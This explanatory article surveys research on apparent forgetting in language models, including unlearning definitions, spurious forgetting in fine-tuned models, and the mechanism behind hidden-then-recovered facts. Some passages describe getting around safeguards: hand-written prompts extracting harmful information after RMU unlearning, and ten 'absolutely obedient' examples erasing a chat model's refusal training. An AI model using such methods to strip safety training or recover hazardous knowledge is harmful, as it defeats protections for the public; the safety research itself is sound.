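# Apparent forgetting in large language models, and how to test for it

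## What does it mean for a language model to forget something?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers (billions of them in today's larger models) set during training. When developers train a finished model further, it often stops giving answers it used to give. People call this forgetting, but the word covers two different events. In *removal*, the weights no longer contain the information. In *suppression*, the weights still contain it, but the model does not produce it under ordinary use. The neutral term *apparent forgetting* means that a model stops producing information it used to produce, whether or not the weights still contain it.

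A developer who accidentally damages a useful skill will hope it was only suppressed, because it may then be recoverable with little effort. But if the goal is to delete instructions for making a weapon, the developer needs to remove them, because anyone who obtains the weights may be able to undo suppression.

### Weights, training and test scores

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) describes a training procedure, gradient descent, whose outline still holds. The procedure measures the error by comparing the network's output with the desired output, calculates how a small change to each weight would alter that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a language model,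 the desired output is usually the next word of a real text.

Pretraining is the first, general round of training, on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any later, smaller round, for example to make the model follow instructions or teach it new facts.

No weight in a language model is devoted to a single fact. The weights that help produce the capital of France also help produce French grammar and cooking recipes, and a step of gradient descent on new data changes them without preserving those other uses. Researchers saw the consequences in small networks decades ago. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts how learning a new set of patterns could, under certain conditions, suddenly and completely erase what a network had learned before. The researchers who observed this called it catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting,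 and suspected that the cause was the single set of shared weights, which also lets networks generalise. However, saying that something was erased is a claim about the weights, and an experimenter directly observes only the output.

The usual way to measure a model's output is accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that it answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-choice history questions right, and after fine-tuning on medical texts it gets 30. Random guessing would get about 25, so the model now does little better than chance. Its score could be 30 because it lost its knowledge of history, or because it picked up a habit, such as answering every question in medical terms, that keeps it from using that knowledge.

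In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) make the general point that accuracy at one moment in training cannot show whether fine-tuning erased knowledge or only hid it. They cite earlier work in which a different prompt brought back lost abilities, and work by Zheng and colleagues in which brief training on a few old examples did the same. Zheng and colleagues called such cases *spurious forgetting*, meaning that the model appears to have forgotten information it still stores.

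### An exact definition of removal

Unlearning is further training or editing intended to make a model lose chosen information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) say that an unlearning method has removed the answer to a question if the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different had the true answer been different.

Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), 1948. In an imagined second world, the year is 1949 and the texts give 1949, but everything else is the same. Developers in both worlds pretrain a model and then apply the same unlearning method to it. The two sets of weights will differ in any case, because training involves chance. The test is whether any of the difference comes from the year. An analyst receives one set of weights, without a label, and may do anything with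 it. If the analyst can tell which world it came from more reliably than by tossing a coin, the weights still contain information about the year.

In symbols, let Y be the correct answer, treated as a random quantity that could be 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One can write it as

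I(U(θ), Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ))

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the year before anyone looks at the weights, and H(Y | U(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If both years are equally likely at the start, H(Y) is one bit. Weights that always reveal the year leave no uncertainty, so they carry the whole bit. After full removal the analyst is as uncertain as before, and the mutual information is zero. There is also middle ground. If the analyst names the right year 90% of the time, at most about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the weights carry at least 0.53.

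All this concerns the model's weights rather than its answers, so a model can fail a question without having forgotten the fact. Suppose a method trains the model to give the wrong year, so that it now answers 1949 in our world and 1948 in the other. It scores zero on the question in both worlds, but its weights still contain the full bit, because anyone who knows about the method can recover the right year by switching the answer. Similarly, a model that refuses to answer may still have the year in its weights.

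This standard is demanding because mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to extract a fact. Weights that would yield the year only after a vast computation still count as carrying it. No one can check the condition directly for a real model, because that would require pretraining again on data with altered histories. Researchers have to estimate whether it holds by trying to extract the information.

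Deeb and Roger limit the definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. A model may have lost every sentence about the WHO's founding and still know roughly what the WHO is and what range historical dates fall in, which is enough to rule out a founding a million years ago. A correct answer to such a coarse question is therefore little evidence that the model still stores the date. For such questions, the definition would also require too much of the unlearning method, because zero mutual information would mean destroying the general knowledge that makes the guess possible.

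General knowledge does not help a model choose between 1948 and 1949 as a founding year. But a tester still has to check whether the model can produce the same fact in another form. If it can still report that the fiftieth anniversary was in 1998, it can get the founding year by subtraction.

### What a recovery proves, and what a failure proves

If a test recovers a seemingly lost fact from a model without supplying it, the fact was still stored in the model. Failing to recover the fact doesn't prove that it is gone, because a different test might succeed.

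If the analyst with the unlabelled weights succeeds 90% of the time, the weights must contain at least enough information to allow that success rate, because nobody can extract what is not there. A 50% success rate doesn't set an upper limit on the information, since the analyst may have used a poor method. For the same reason, Deeb and Roger say that high accuracy after a recovery attempt means the mutual information has to be high, while accuracy near chance means only that it is "probably low".

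The unlearning method RMU shows how negative results can mislead. RMU disturbs a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that represent its input at each layer) when a prompt touches on harmful subjects. Simple classifiers trained to read the missing answers from those hidden states do badly, and many automated attacks also fail. A tester who used only the classifiers would have concluded that the harmful information was gone, but people were able to extract some of it with prompts they wrote by hand to get around the unlearning.

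The test must also avoid supplying the fact. If a model is retrained on the question being tested, a correct answer doesn't show that it had retained the fact, because it may have just learned it again. Related facts in the retraining data may also let the model infer the answer. Deeb and Roger therefore set a condition for their retraining test that training on one group of facts should not raise accuracy on the tested facts in a model that had never trained on either. A model that never had the information and goes through the same test is called a *control model*. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a rise in accuracy comes from retained knowledge or new learning.

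A single clean recovery can establish that a model stored a fact, but failing to recover the fact only makes it more likely that it was removed. Failures are stronger evidence of removal when the tests are of different kinds, and when the same tests recover information from models known to be suppressing it.

### The distinction before language models

Psychologists met the same problem in people. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus considered a poem that someone learns by heart and then leaves alone for half a year. However hard the person tries, they can recall only isolated fragments. Yet relearning the poem takes noticeably fewer repetitions than learning it did the first time, and fewer than learning a similar new poem of the same length. The comparison with a new poem matters because a practised memoriser may learn any poem faster than before. The new poem serves the same purpose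 as the control model in the tests above.

Ebbinghaus made a measure of this, which psychologists call savings. If L is the time needed to learn something at first, and L_t the time needed to relearn it after a delay t, savings are

Q(t) = (L − L_t) / L

Ebbinghaus tested only himself, using rows of thirteen nonsense syllables. After an hour, relearning them took about half the original effort. After a day, the first learning still saved him about a third of the work, and after a month about a fifth. The one-month figure is the least secure, because Murre and Dros, in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015), obtained a very similar curve except at 31 days, where their savings were much lower.

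How much does such a number reveal about what remains in storage? Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, give conditions under which it reveals exactly that. Suppose the strength of a memory grows in proportion to learning time, at a rate ν, and a fraction f(t) of it survives the delay. Relearning has to make up the difference:

νL = νL·f(t) + νL_t

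Dividing by νL gives Q(t) = f(t), so savings equal the surviving fraction, however strong the original learning was. The proof assumes that learning is linear, which fits Ebbinghaus's data well. But we have no reason to expect linear learning in neural networks in general, so fast relearning in a network is better evidence that something survived than of how much survived. Even showing that something survived requires a comparison. Deeb and Roger object to using relearning times alone because, without a reliable baseline, a given number of fine-tuning steps could indicate either hidden information or new learning.

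In relearning, the learner always sees the old material again. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) avoided this in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They called a memory *available* if it is in storage and *accessible* if a person can retrieve it under the conditions at hand. An available but inaccessible memory in a person corresponds to suppressed information in a language model.

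They tested 948 high-school pupils in and around Toronto on word lists sorted into categories, such as "cow" and "rat" under four-footed animals, and analysed the 929 complete records. Pupils heard each list in the same way, category names included. At recall, half got answer sheets printed with the category names and half got sheets with blank numbered lines. Since the two groups were treated differently only from that point on, they must have had the same words in storage. The pupils given the names recalled more on every list, though the gap was too small to be reliable on the shortest list with the largest categories. The gain was largest for 48 words in 48 categories, where recall rose by 19.8 words (126%), from roughly 16 to 35.

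Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether pupils were just guessing words from the category names. On the list with the smallest reliable gain, pupils given the names wrote down 3.1 more words on average and got 1.7 more correct. Based on norms of how often people name each word when they hear its category, lucky guesses would account for only about 0.16 correct words. They concluded that what a person can retrieve is no guide to what the person has stored, though they did not claim that nothing decays. Their conclusion applies almost unchanged to language models.

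With artificial networks, researchers could also look at the weights themselves. Hinton and Plaut trained a network of 120 units on 100 random pairings of binary strings until it had learned them perfectly. They then taught it 5 new pairings without rehearsing the old ones, which worsened its performance on the original 100, and retrained it on only some of those. Early in retraining, performance on the omitted pairings improved very nearly as much as on the included ones, even when retraining covered just 10 of the 100.

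Their explanation is that knowledge of each pairing is spread across many connections, so retraining on some pairings pushes all the weights back towards their old values. A network with two weights illustrates this, since its weights are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The settings that satisfy one pairing form a straight line, those that satisfy another form a second line, and the trained network sits where the lines cross. If the point is moved off the crossing in a random direction, a small step straight towards one line will, more often than not, also bring it closer to the other. In larger networks, the size of the effect depends on how much the random inputs overlap. The expected benefit to another pairing shrinks as the network grows if the inputs hardly overlap, but not if they overlap as they did in this experiment.

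This improvement could be the return of old knowledge, or retraining may have taught the network something useful for all the pairings, which would also help a network that had never seen them. In *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, Atkins and Murre (1998) called improvement that depends on the original learning "recovery" and improvement that does not "generalisation". They found recovery without generalisation in networks with a hidden layer (units between input and output). The amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards their earlier values. Stone and Jupp (2007) later analysed the effect under the name *Free-Lunch Learning*.

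In *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1995), Harvey and Stone left all the old pairings out of the retraining. They damaged a network's performance on one task by training it on a second, then trained it on an unrelated third task and measured its performance on the first. After one pass through the new data, performance on the first task had improved in 241 of 380 runs. After the fifth pass, the share of runs showing improvement had dropped below half. When they damaged the weights with random noise instead, the share stayed above half for all 50 passes. These counts don't measure how much performance improved.

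Harvey and Stone also report Hinton's suggestion that training on the third task may instead just make the network's outputs less extreme, which would lower the average error on the first task without restoring any particular answer. Counting correct answers is therefore a better test of whether a fact survived than measuring the drop in average error.

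## Does further training erase the facts a model had learned?

To find out whether fine-tuning erases facts, a researcher has to know which facts the model had learned, and that is hard to establish for a model pretrained on a large part of the web. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on invented facts. They then followed the same steps as Hinton and Plaut. They gave the model new training that made its old answers worse, retrained it on some of the old material and tested it on the rest.

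### An experiment with invented people

Each invented person has a name and six attributes: birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. Curtis Chase Emley, for example, was born on May 28, 1952, in Elk Grove, California, studied to be a paramedic at Kansas State University, and works for HP in Palo Alto.

The researchers first pretrained the model on biographies of 100,000 such people, with five short texts per person giving the same facts in different words. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about those people, a stage they call Task 0. This gave the model practice in answering questions but no new facts. In Task 1, they fine-tuned it on the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people.

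Task 0 accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. At 48 questions a step, the model had by then seen 7,200 of the 120,000 questions about the new people, or 6%. Zheng and colleagues found it implausible that so little training had erased so many facts, and tried to recover them.

The researchers took checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training, fine-tuned each for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps of Task 1 scored nearly 100% on this test. The checkpoint from the end of Task 1, after about 25 passes through the new questions, still scored 96%.

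The retraining is very unlikely to have taught the model the tested facts, because the researchers drew each person's attributes at random. Learning thousands of other people's birthdays doesn't help the model work out Emley's. There are 67,200 possible birthdays, 300 universities and 100 majors, so guesses would rarely be right. Only the employer's city follows from another attribute, and the model still needs to know the employer to work it out.

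The recovery runs on early pretraining checkpoints serve as the control. An early checkpoint has learned few of the biographies, so it has little to recover, but it gets the same retraining and the same practice in answering questions. Zheng and colleagues reason that a model without the tested facts should score close to zero. An early checkpoint is an imperfect control because it has also had less practice in storing biographies of any kind. A model fully pretrained on a different 100,000 people would be a better control, though even that model probably couldn't do much better than guess, because the attributes are random.

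The researchers' graph of the collapse and the recovery needs careful reading because its two curves show different measures. The collapse curve shows first-token accuracy, the average probability the model gives to the first token (a word or part of a word) of the right answer. The recovery curve shows exact match, the share of questions for which the model's preferred answer is entirely right. If a model gave the first token of every right answer a probability of 40%, gave every alternative a lower one, and then completed the answer correctly, it would score 40% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

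The change of measure could explain some of the gap in the graph, but not most of it. Zheng and colleagues also report an exact-match score for Task 0 at the end of Task 1, without any recovery training, and it is 11%. Retraining on other people's facts raised that score to 96%. Task 1 may have overwritten the remaining 4% of the facts, or a single pass of retraining may have failed to recover them.

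The retraining was extensive, using half of Task 0. Task 0 covers all 100,000 people according to the paper's main text, but only the first 50,000 according to an appendix. Even on the lower count, half of it is 150,000 questions, about twenty times as many as it took to ruin the old answers. The result is strong evidence that the facts were still in the weights, but it doesn't show that they can be recovered with little training.

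The collapse also appeared when the researchers trained the model on five new tasks in a row, and when the new questions asked for two attributes at once. Lowering the learning rate, so that each step changed the weights less, only delayed it. With one common training algorithm, the collapse came after about 200 steps at the original rate and after 1,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. This is evidence against the idea that the collapse is just a sudden disruption at the start of fine-tuning. However, the model forgot little when each new task covered as few as 20 people.

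This result may not fully carry over to real models. Pretraining ran for 80,000 steps, each on 96 passages of 512 tokens, for a total of about 3.9 billion tokens. Since the data contained only half a million short biographies, the model must have seen each one dozens of times. Many facts appear far less often in real pretraining data, and facts learned less thoroughly may not survive further training as well.

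### A definition of spurious forgetting

Zheng and colleagues also turn the experiment into a definition. Let M_A be the model after it has learned an old task A, and M_B the same model after further training on a new task B. Let M_A′ be the model after recovery training on a third set of data, which shares no facts with A or B and so cannot simply teach A again. If L(M) is a model's average error on the test questions for A, forgetting is spurious when

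L(M_B) ≫ L(M_A) and L(M_A′) = L(M_A)

The first condition is that the new training badly damaged performance on the old task, and the second is that recovery training fully restored it.

Read strictly, the equality is too demanding, because a model that recovers to 96% does not satisfy it. It makes more sense to apply the definition to each fact separately and say that at least most of the forgetting was spurious. The definition is also narrower than Deeb and Roger's, since a fact can remain in the weights even if this kind of recovery training does not recover it.

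Zheng and colleagues say the answers disappeared because the model lost "task alignment", their term for its ability to apply its knowledge to a given task.

### Do ten refusals bring back old safety training?

The same researchers had earlier seen a similar collapse and recovery in a real chat model, Llama 2 7B Chat, which its developers had trained to refuse dangerous requests. It had a safety score of 100% on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, meaning that it complied with none of them. The researchers fine-tuned it for ten passes on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, a method from earlier work by Qi and colleagues, and the score dropped to 0%. They then used the original model to write refusals to ten harmful requests and trained the damaged model on those for another ten passes. The score rose to about 99%.

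The numbers are similar to the biography result, but they are much weaker evidence that something had survived. A model can't work out one person's birthday from another's, whereas refusing is much the same for any request. Ten examples may be enough to teach refusal from scratch, and a model that has just learned to refuse will also refuse requests it has never seen.

Zheng and colleagues argue that ten examples could hardly undo safety training, which typically involves more than 100,000. This assumes that a lot of training teaches a model a lot. If safety training mainly produced one simple habit, a few examples might remove it and a few more might restore it.

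A control would help here too, such as giving the same ten refusals to the base version of Llama 2, which never had the safety training, and measuring its score on AdvBench. If it also reached 99%, the recovery would show only that refusing is easy to learn. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones. Even if the repaired model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, that ability may come from pretraining rather than from the safety training.

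Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the eight tasks in TRACE, one after another. The tasks include question answering, code completion and mathematical reasoning. The model's accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during later training. This resembles what Harvey and Stone saw in small networks after training on an unrelated task. But real tasks like these may overlap, as the researchers note, so a later task might reteach part of an earlier one. Their results with invented people are therefore still their best evidence.

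### What instruction tuning does to older knowledge

Other researchers had already asked this question about instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a base model (one straight out of pretraining) on pairs of requests and good replies so that it follows instructions. The tuned model sometimes fails at problems the base model could solve, a loss that developers call the alignment tax.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, suggest that the model is attempting the wrong task. They propose that a language model infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data without erasing the abilities that other tasks need. When they made prompts look less like the fine-tuning data but still require the same ability, some of the lost abilities came back.

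Changing the prompt does not change the weights, so if a model succeeds with a new prompt that doesn't reveal the answer, that is good evidence that it still had the ability. The evidence is about abilities, though, and individual facts may not behave the same way.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), describe a dispute between this view and the view that fine-tuning trades general knowledge for specialised skill. Their own results partly support both views, depending on how long the fine-tuning lasts. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 for ten passes through a set of instructions called Alpaca. During training, they tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects, and ARC, which they used to test common-sense knowledge.

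They then tried to restore the fine-tuned models by training them on ordinary web text, to readapt them to plain text after the requests and replies. They limited this to one pass through about 40,000 passages, which had as many tokens as the instructions. To avoid teaching new facts, they chose passages that Llama already predicted well, which they reasoned were probably in its pretraining data. On another 10,000 passages, the restored models predicted text about as well as the base model did, however far they had drifted before.

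For the first few passes of instruction tuning, the fine-tuned models mostly scored below the base model, but the restored models matched or beat it. Zhang and colleagues call this stage pseudo forgetting. In later passes, restoring still helped but no longer closed the gap, which they call actual forgetting. Actual forgetting began after four passes in the 7-billion-parameter model and after two in the 13-billion-parameter model.

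The whole argument depends on differences of a few percentage points. In the researchers' charts, MMLU accuracy stays between roughly 41% and 47% for the smaller model and between 51% and 55% for the larger one. The probability of an answer in the right format rose above 95% early in training and stayed there, so the drop was not caused by models failing to pick one of the options.

The first stage would be more convincing with another control, a base model given the same extra text. Without it, restored models that beat the base model may have done so because they learned something from that text. The passages come from a web crawl from the fortieth week of 2023 (labelled 2023-40), after Llama 2 came out, so some may have been new to the model even though it predicted them well.

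The only evidence that the second stage erased facts is that an attempt to recover them failed. The attempt aimed to restore the models' handling of plain text, and using questions like those in the tests might have brought back more. But the shortfall remained even after measured performance on plain text had recovered, so it is reasonable to infer that some facts were lost. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised too many of the instructions and become overconfident.

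This doesn't necessarily contradict the biography experiment, where nearly everything was still recoverable after 25 passes. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high, facts of unknown age and strength, and a recovery method that included no practice at answering questions.

### How much does current training seem to lose?

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured the apparent loss in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 pairs of models before and after further training. They compared the answers question by question, because remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

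Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-choice questions correctly before fine-tuning and 70 afterwards. The drop of 10 might result from 14 answers changing from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues count the 14 as forgetting and call the 4 gains backward transfer.

They also correct for luck. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, then its wrong answers reveal how many lucky ones to expect. With accuracy a before training and b after it, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

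F_chance = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

In the example, the model got 20 of 100 answers wrong before training, which implies that about 7 of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Since 30% of answers are wrong after training, about 2 of those 7 will turn wrong without any loss of knowledge. Subtracting these 2 from the 14 answers that turned wrong leaves 12 as the corrected count of forgotten answers.

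The table gives selected overall results from Harmon and colleagues, in percentage points and corrected for chance. The "Known before" figure is the most a model could have lost.

| Model after further training | Kind of training | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (32B) | instruction tuning | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | instruction tuning | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
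| Qwen2.5 Coder (7B) | more pretraining, on code | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| QwQ (32B) | reasoning, from a base model | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| s1.1 (32B) | reasoning, little data | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | reasoning, much data | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | reasoning, much data | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | reasoning, much data | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Most of these models lost between 5% and 20% of what they had known, and several gained more than they lost. Harmon and colleagues conclude that widely used training methods cause far less forgetting than earlier research suggested. There were large exceptions, such as OpenMath2, which lost more than half of what it had appeared to know on the test.

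Larger models generally lost less knowledge, but in the earlier study the larger of the two Llama 2 models started losing it sooner. That study repeated one small set of instructions up to ten times, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this directly. The newer figures come from open models of up to 32 billion weights, so they may not hold for the largest current systems.

The correction for luck is rough because it assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, while a model that lacks a fact may well give the same wrong answer twice. The tests also sample answers with some randomness, so an answer can change between right and wrong without any change in the weights. INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of the size of this noise. The researchers suspect that training hardly changed the model, and its losses and gains of just over one point nearly cancel out.

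Category names can also be misleading. Llama 3.1 lost 25.3 points in "culture" during instruction tuning, but that category consists of two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The categories made up mostly of school and university subjects are a better guide to factual knowledge. In science and technology, the general Qwen2.5 models lost between 4.4 and 6.5 points during instruction tuning, and Llama 3.1 lost 5.9.

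Harmon and colleagues did not test whether the lost answers were recoverable, and they say their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the test failed to elicit it. Their inspection of the answers suggests this happened in several cases. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, where the scoring software had trouble finding them. Others gave a number when the test required a letter. Code-trained models appeared to forget a lot when the researchers tested them with prompts meant for chat models, but considerably less when the prompt included a few worked examples.

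Harmon and colleagues also describe follow-up work on what happens during a single round of fine-tuning. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models often fail at problems they had solved at earlier checkpoints. Their remedy, drawing answers from several recent checkpoints in turn, recovers the solutions from older weights, so it is not evidence that the final weights still contain them.

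One could find out how much of the measured loss is real by retraining the model on some of the questions it no longer answers and testing it on the others, as Zheng and colleagues did. That would be harder with real subjects than with invented people. Training on some chemistry questions can help a model answer others, and there is no otherwise identical copy of Llama 3.1 that never read any chemistry to compare it with.

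## Why can a stored fact become inaccessible, and then return?

In the biography experiment, most of the lost answers came back only after the researchers retrained the model on other old questions. Palit and colleagues found that many lost answers can also come back while a model trains on new facts alone. They attribute this to a *common shift*, in which learning the new facts moves the hidden states for all the old facts in the same direction. The shift hides the old answers, and later training partly reverses it.

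### Collapse, recovery and erosion

The researchers trained a small Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. Each attribute, such as hometown or employer, had between 127 and 221 possible answers. They randomly split these answers in half, using one half for group A and the other for group B. Once the model had learned all the facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people without training it on the old biographies again. They measured recall by checking the first token of each answer, using sentences worded differently from those in training.

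When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers came only from group B's half, recall of group B was largely unaffected at first, but recall of group A collapsed within a few dozen steps, before the model had learned most of the new facts. Recall of group A partly recovered as the model learned those facts, then declined slowly and did not recover again.

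In a version of the model with feedforward layers, which most language models have, recall of group A fell to 53% by step 30, returned to 93%, and later declined to 75%. In a version without those layers, recall fell to 12%.

Since the new biographies contained nothing about group A, whose answers were random, the recovery is good evidence that the facts were still stored.

### A toy example of a hidden answer

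To choose the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model has learned that an invented woman, Ada Brook, comes from Boston, one of six possible cities. It then learns about new people, who all come from the last three cities in the table. This adds 6 to those cities' scores, whoever the question is about. All the numbers are invented.

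| City | Half | Score before | Score after the shift | Score with the shift subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | old | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Denver | old | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Miami | old | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lyon | new | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Turin | new | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Ghent | new | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Softmax, the usual way to convert scores to probabilities, makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. Boston starts with a probability of 92%. After the shift, Lyon becomes the most likely answer and Boston's probability drops to 9%, so an accuracy test would count the fact as forgotten. But Boston still ranks first among the old cities, and subtracting 6 from the new cities' scores restores the original answer. The subtraction can't have supplied that answer, because it is the same for every person.

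The shift does not change the answer for an old acquaintance from Turin, because all three cities in the new half rise together and Turin stays ahead of the other two. This is why group B's answers stayed the same during the collapse.

If fine-tuning had also lowered Boston's own score from 8 to 4, Denver would lead the old half, and subtracting the constant would not make Boston the top answer again. That damage affects only one fact, so a correction shared by all facts cannot repair it.

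The trained Transformer behaved much like the example. At the lowest point, the simpler version recalled only 12% of group A's facts, but for 86% of the group's facts it still ranked the right answer first among the old half of the answers. Each half had at least 63 answers, so guessing would be right less than 2% of the time. This test requires only the fine-tuned weights, without retraining or the original model.

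### Why all the old hidden states move together

To find the source of the shift, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller network, an associative memory, which does nothing but look up answers. Each fact i has a *key*, a list of numbers that represents the question, and a *value*, which is the answer. The key is

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is a vector shared by all facts, and e_i is a random vector specific to fact i. Both have length 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Questions to a language model also have something in common, since a question about one person's hometown looks much like one about another's.

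The network multiplies the key by a first set of weights, W₁, to get a hidden state. It then normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a second set of weights, the readout W₂, to get the scores:

h_i = W₁k_i

z_i = W₂ (√d · h_i / ‖h_i‖)

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state and ‖h_i‖ is its length. Normalisation gives every hidden state the same length without changing its direction. All Transformers contain layers that do something similar.

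The researchers trained this network on old sets A and B, with their answers in different halves of the vocabulary, and then on new facts with answers only in B's half. For each new fact b, let δ_b be the direction in which moving its hidden state would increase the error fastest. With n new facts, gradient descent changes the first set of weights at the rate

dW₁/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b δ_b k_bᵀ

where t is training time and δ_b k_bᵀ is the grid of products of each entry of δ_b with each entry of k_b. An old fact a is not in the new data, but its hidden state is W₁k_a, so it changes whenever W₁ does. Multiplying both sides by k_a gives

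dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

The quantity k_b · k_a measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 for identical keys of length 1 and 0 for keys with nothing in common. Long random lists barely overlap, so the fact-specific parts contribute little and the overlap is close to α. In the researchers' main setting, with α at 0.5 and 128 entries per key, overlaps typically fall within about 0.08 of 0.5. Replacing each overlap with α gives

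dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of δ_b over the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on a, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction and at the same speed. The more the keys have in common, the faster they move.

The errors don't cancel out in the averaging here because the network at first spreads its guesses for the new facts over both halves of the vocabulary, while all the right answers are in one half. Each new fact therefore pushes probability towards that half. When the researchers drew new answers from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together almost as far, but the movement favoured the half that had held all the new answers only a tenth as much, and recall did not collapse. So a shared movement hides old answers only if it raises other answers' scores relative to theirs.

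At the lowest point, the small network recalled 17% of set A, but it still ranked the right answer first within the old half for 93% of the facts. When the researchers removed only the part of the change in W₁ that acts on the shared list μ, recall rose to 100%.

### Why normalisation brings the answers back

A hidden state has a part along the shared direction and an individual part, which carries the information about its own fact. Normalisation fixes the total length, so one part can grow only if the other shrinks. For example, if the individual part has length 3 and the shared part is zero, scaling the state to a total length of 1 gives an individual part of length 1. If a shared part of length 4 is added at a right angle before scaling, the total length becomes 5, and the individual part is only 0.6 after scaling.

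Early in fine-tuning, this shrinking reduces the error on the new facts. The network has never seen these facts and gives confident wrong answers, so shrinking the facts' individual parts weakens those answers. Later, those parts carry the right answers, and the same shrinking increases the error. Gradient descent then reduces the shared part. Since the old keys contain the same shared list, their hidden states move back too, and the readout can produce their answers again.

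To put this in symbols, let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of a new hidden state's individual part. Palit and colleagues derive

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

The *shared margin*, γ_sh, is how much more the shared direction adds to the right answer's score than to the scores of the answers the network currently favours, averaged over the new facts. The *individual margin*, γ_ind, is the same quantity for the individual parts. Everything else in the formula is positive, so the shift grows when σγ_sh − sγ_ind is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

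When fine-tuning begins, s is zero and the shared margin is positive, because moving towards the right half improves the predictions. This improvement soon stops, since the shared direction cannot identify the right answer within that half. But the shift keeps growing because the individual margin is still negative. With invented values of σ = 1, s = 2, γ_sh = 0.1 and γ_ind = −0.5, the difference is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Once the network has learned the new facts and γ_ind has risen to 0.5, the difference is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the shift shrinks.

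This formula assumes that s and σ are the same for all new facts. The researchers also used a fuller version without that assumption. Given the margins measured during training, it reproduced the size of the shift to within 1% of its range.

The recovery starts late because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each answer. The error on a single new fact enters that fact's hidden state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts, while the error common to all of them enters with weight α. With 128 new facts and α at 0.5, the common error has 64 times the weight.

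Without normalisation, the formula becomes ds/dt = αγ_sh. This removes the term that reverses the shift, and in the experiment the old answers never came back.

### Why some answers do not return

Each old hidden state also moves slightly in its own direction, because its key overlaps more with some new keys than with others. Nothing in the equations reverses these individual movements, so they build up as long as the network makes errors on the new facts. They also pull old facts towards particular wrong answers. When the small network got a fact from set A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as it gave the answer to a random new fact.

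Even the common shift does not disappear completely. The force that reverses it weakens as the errors on the new facts shrink, and the readout keeps a bias towards the new answers. Freezing the readout during fine-tuning raised post-recovery recall from 56% to 61%.

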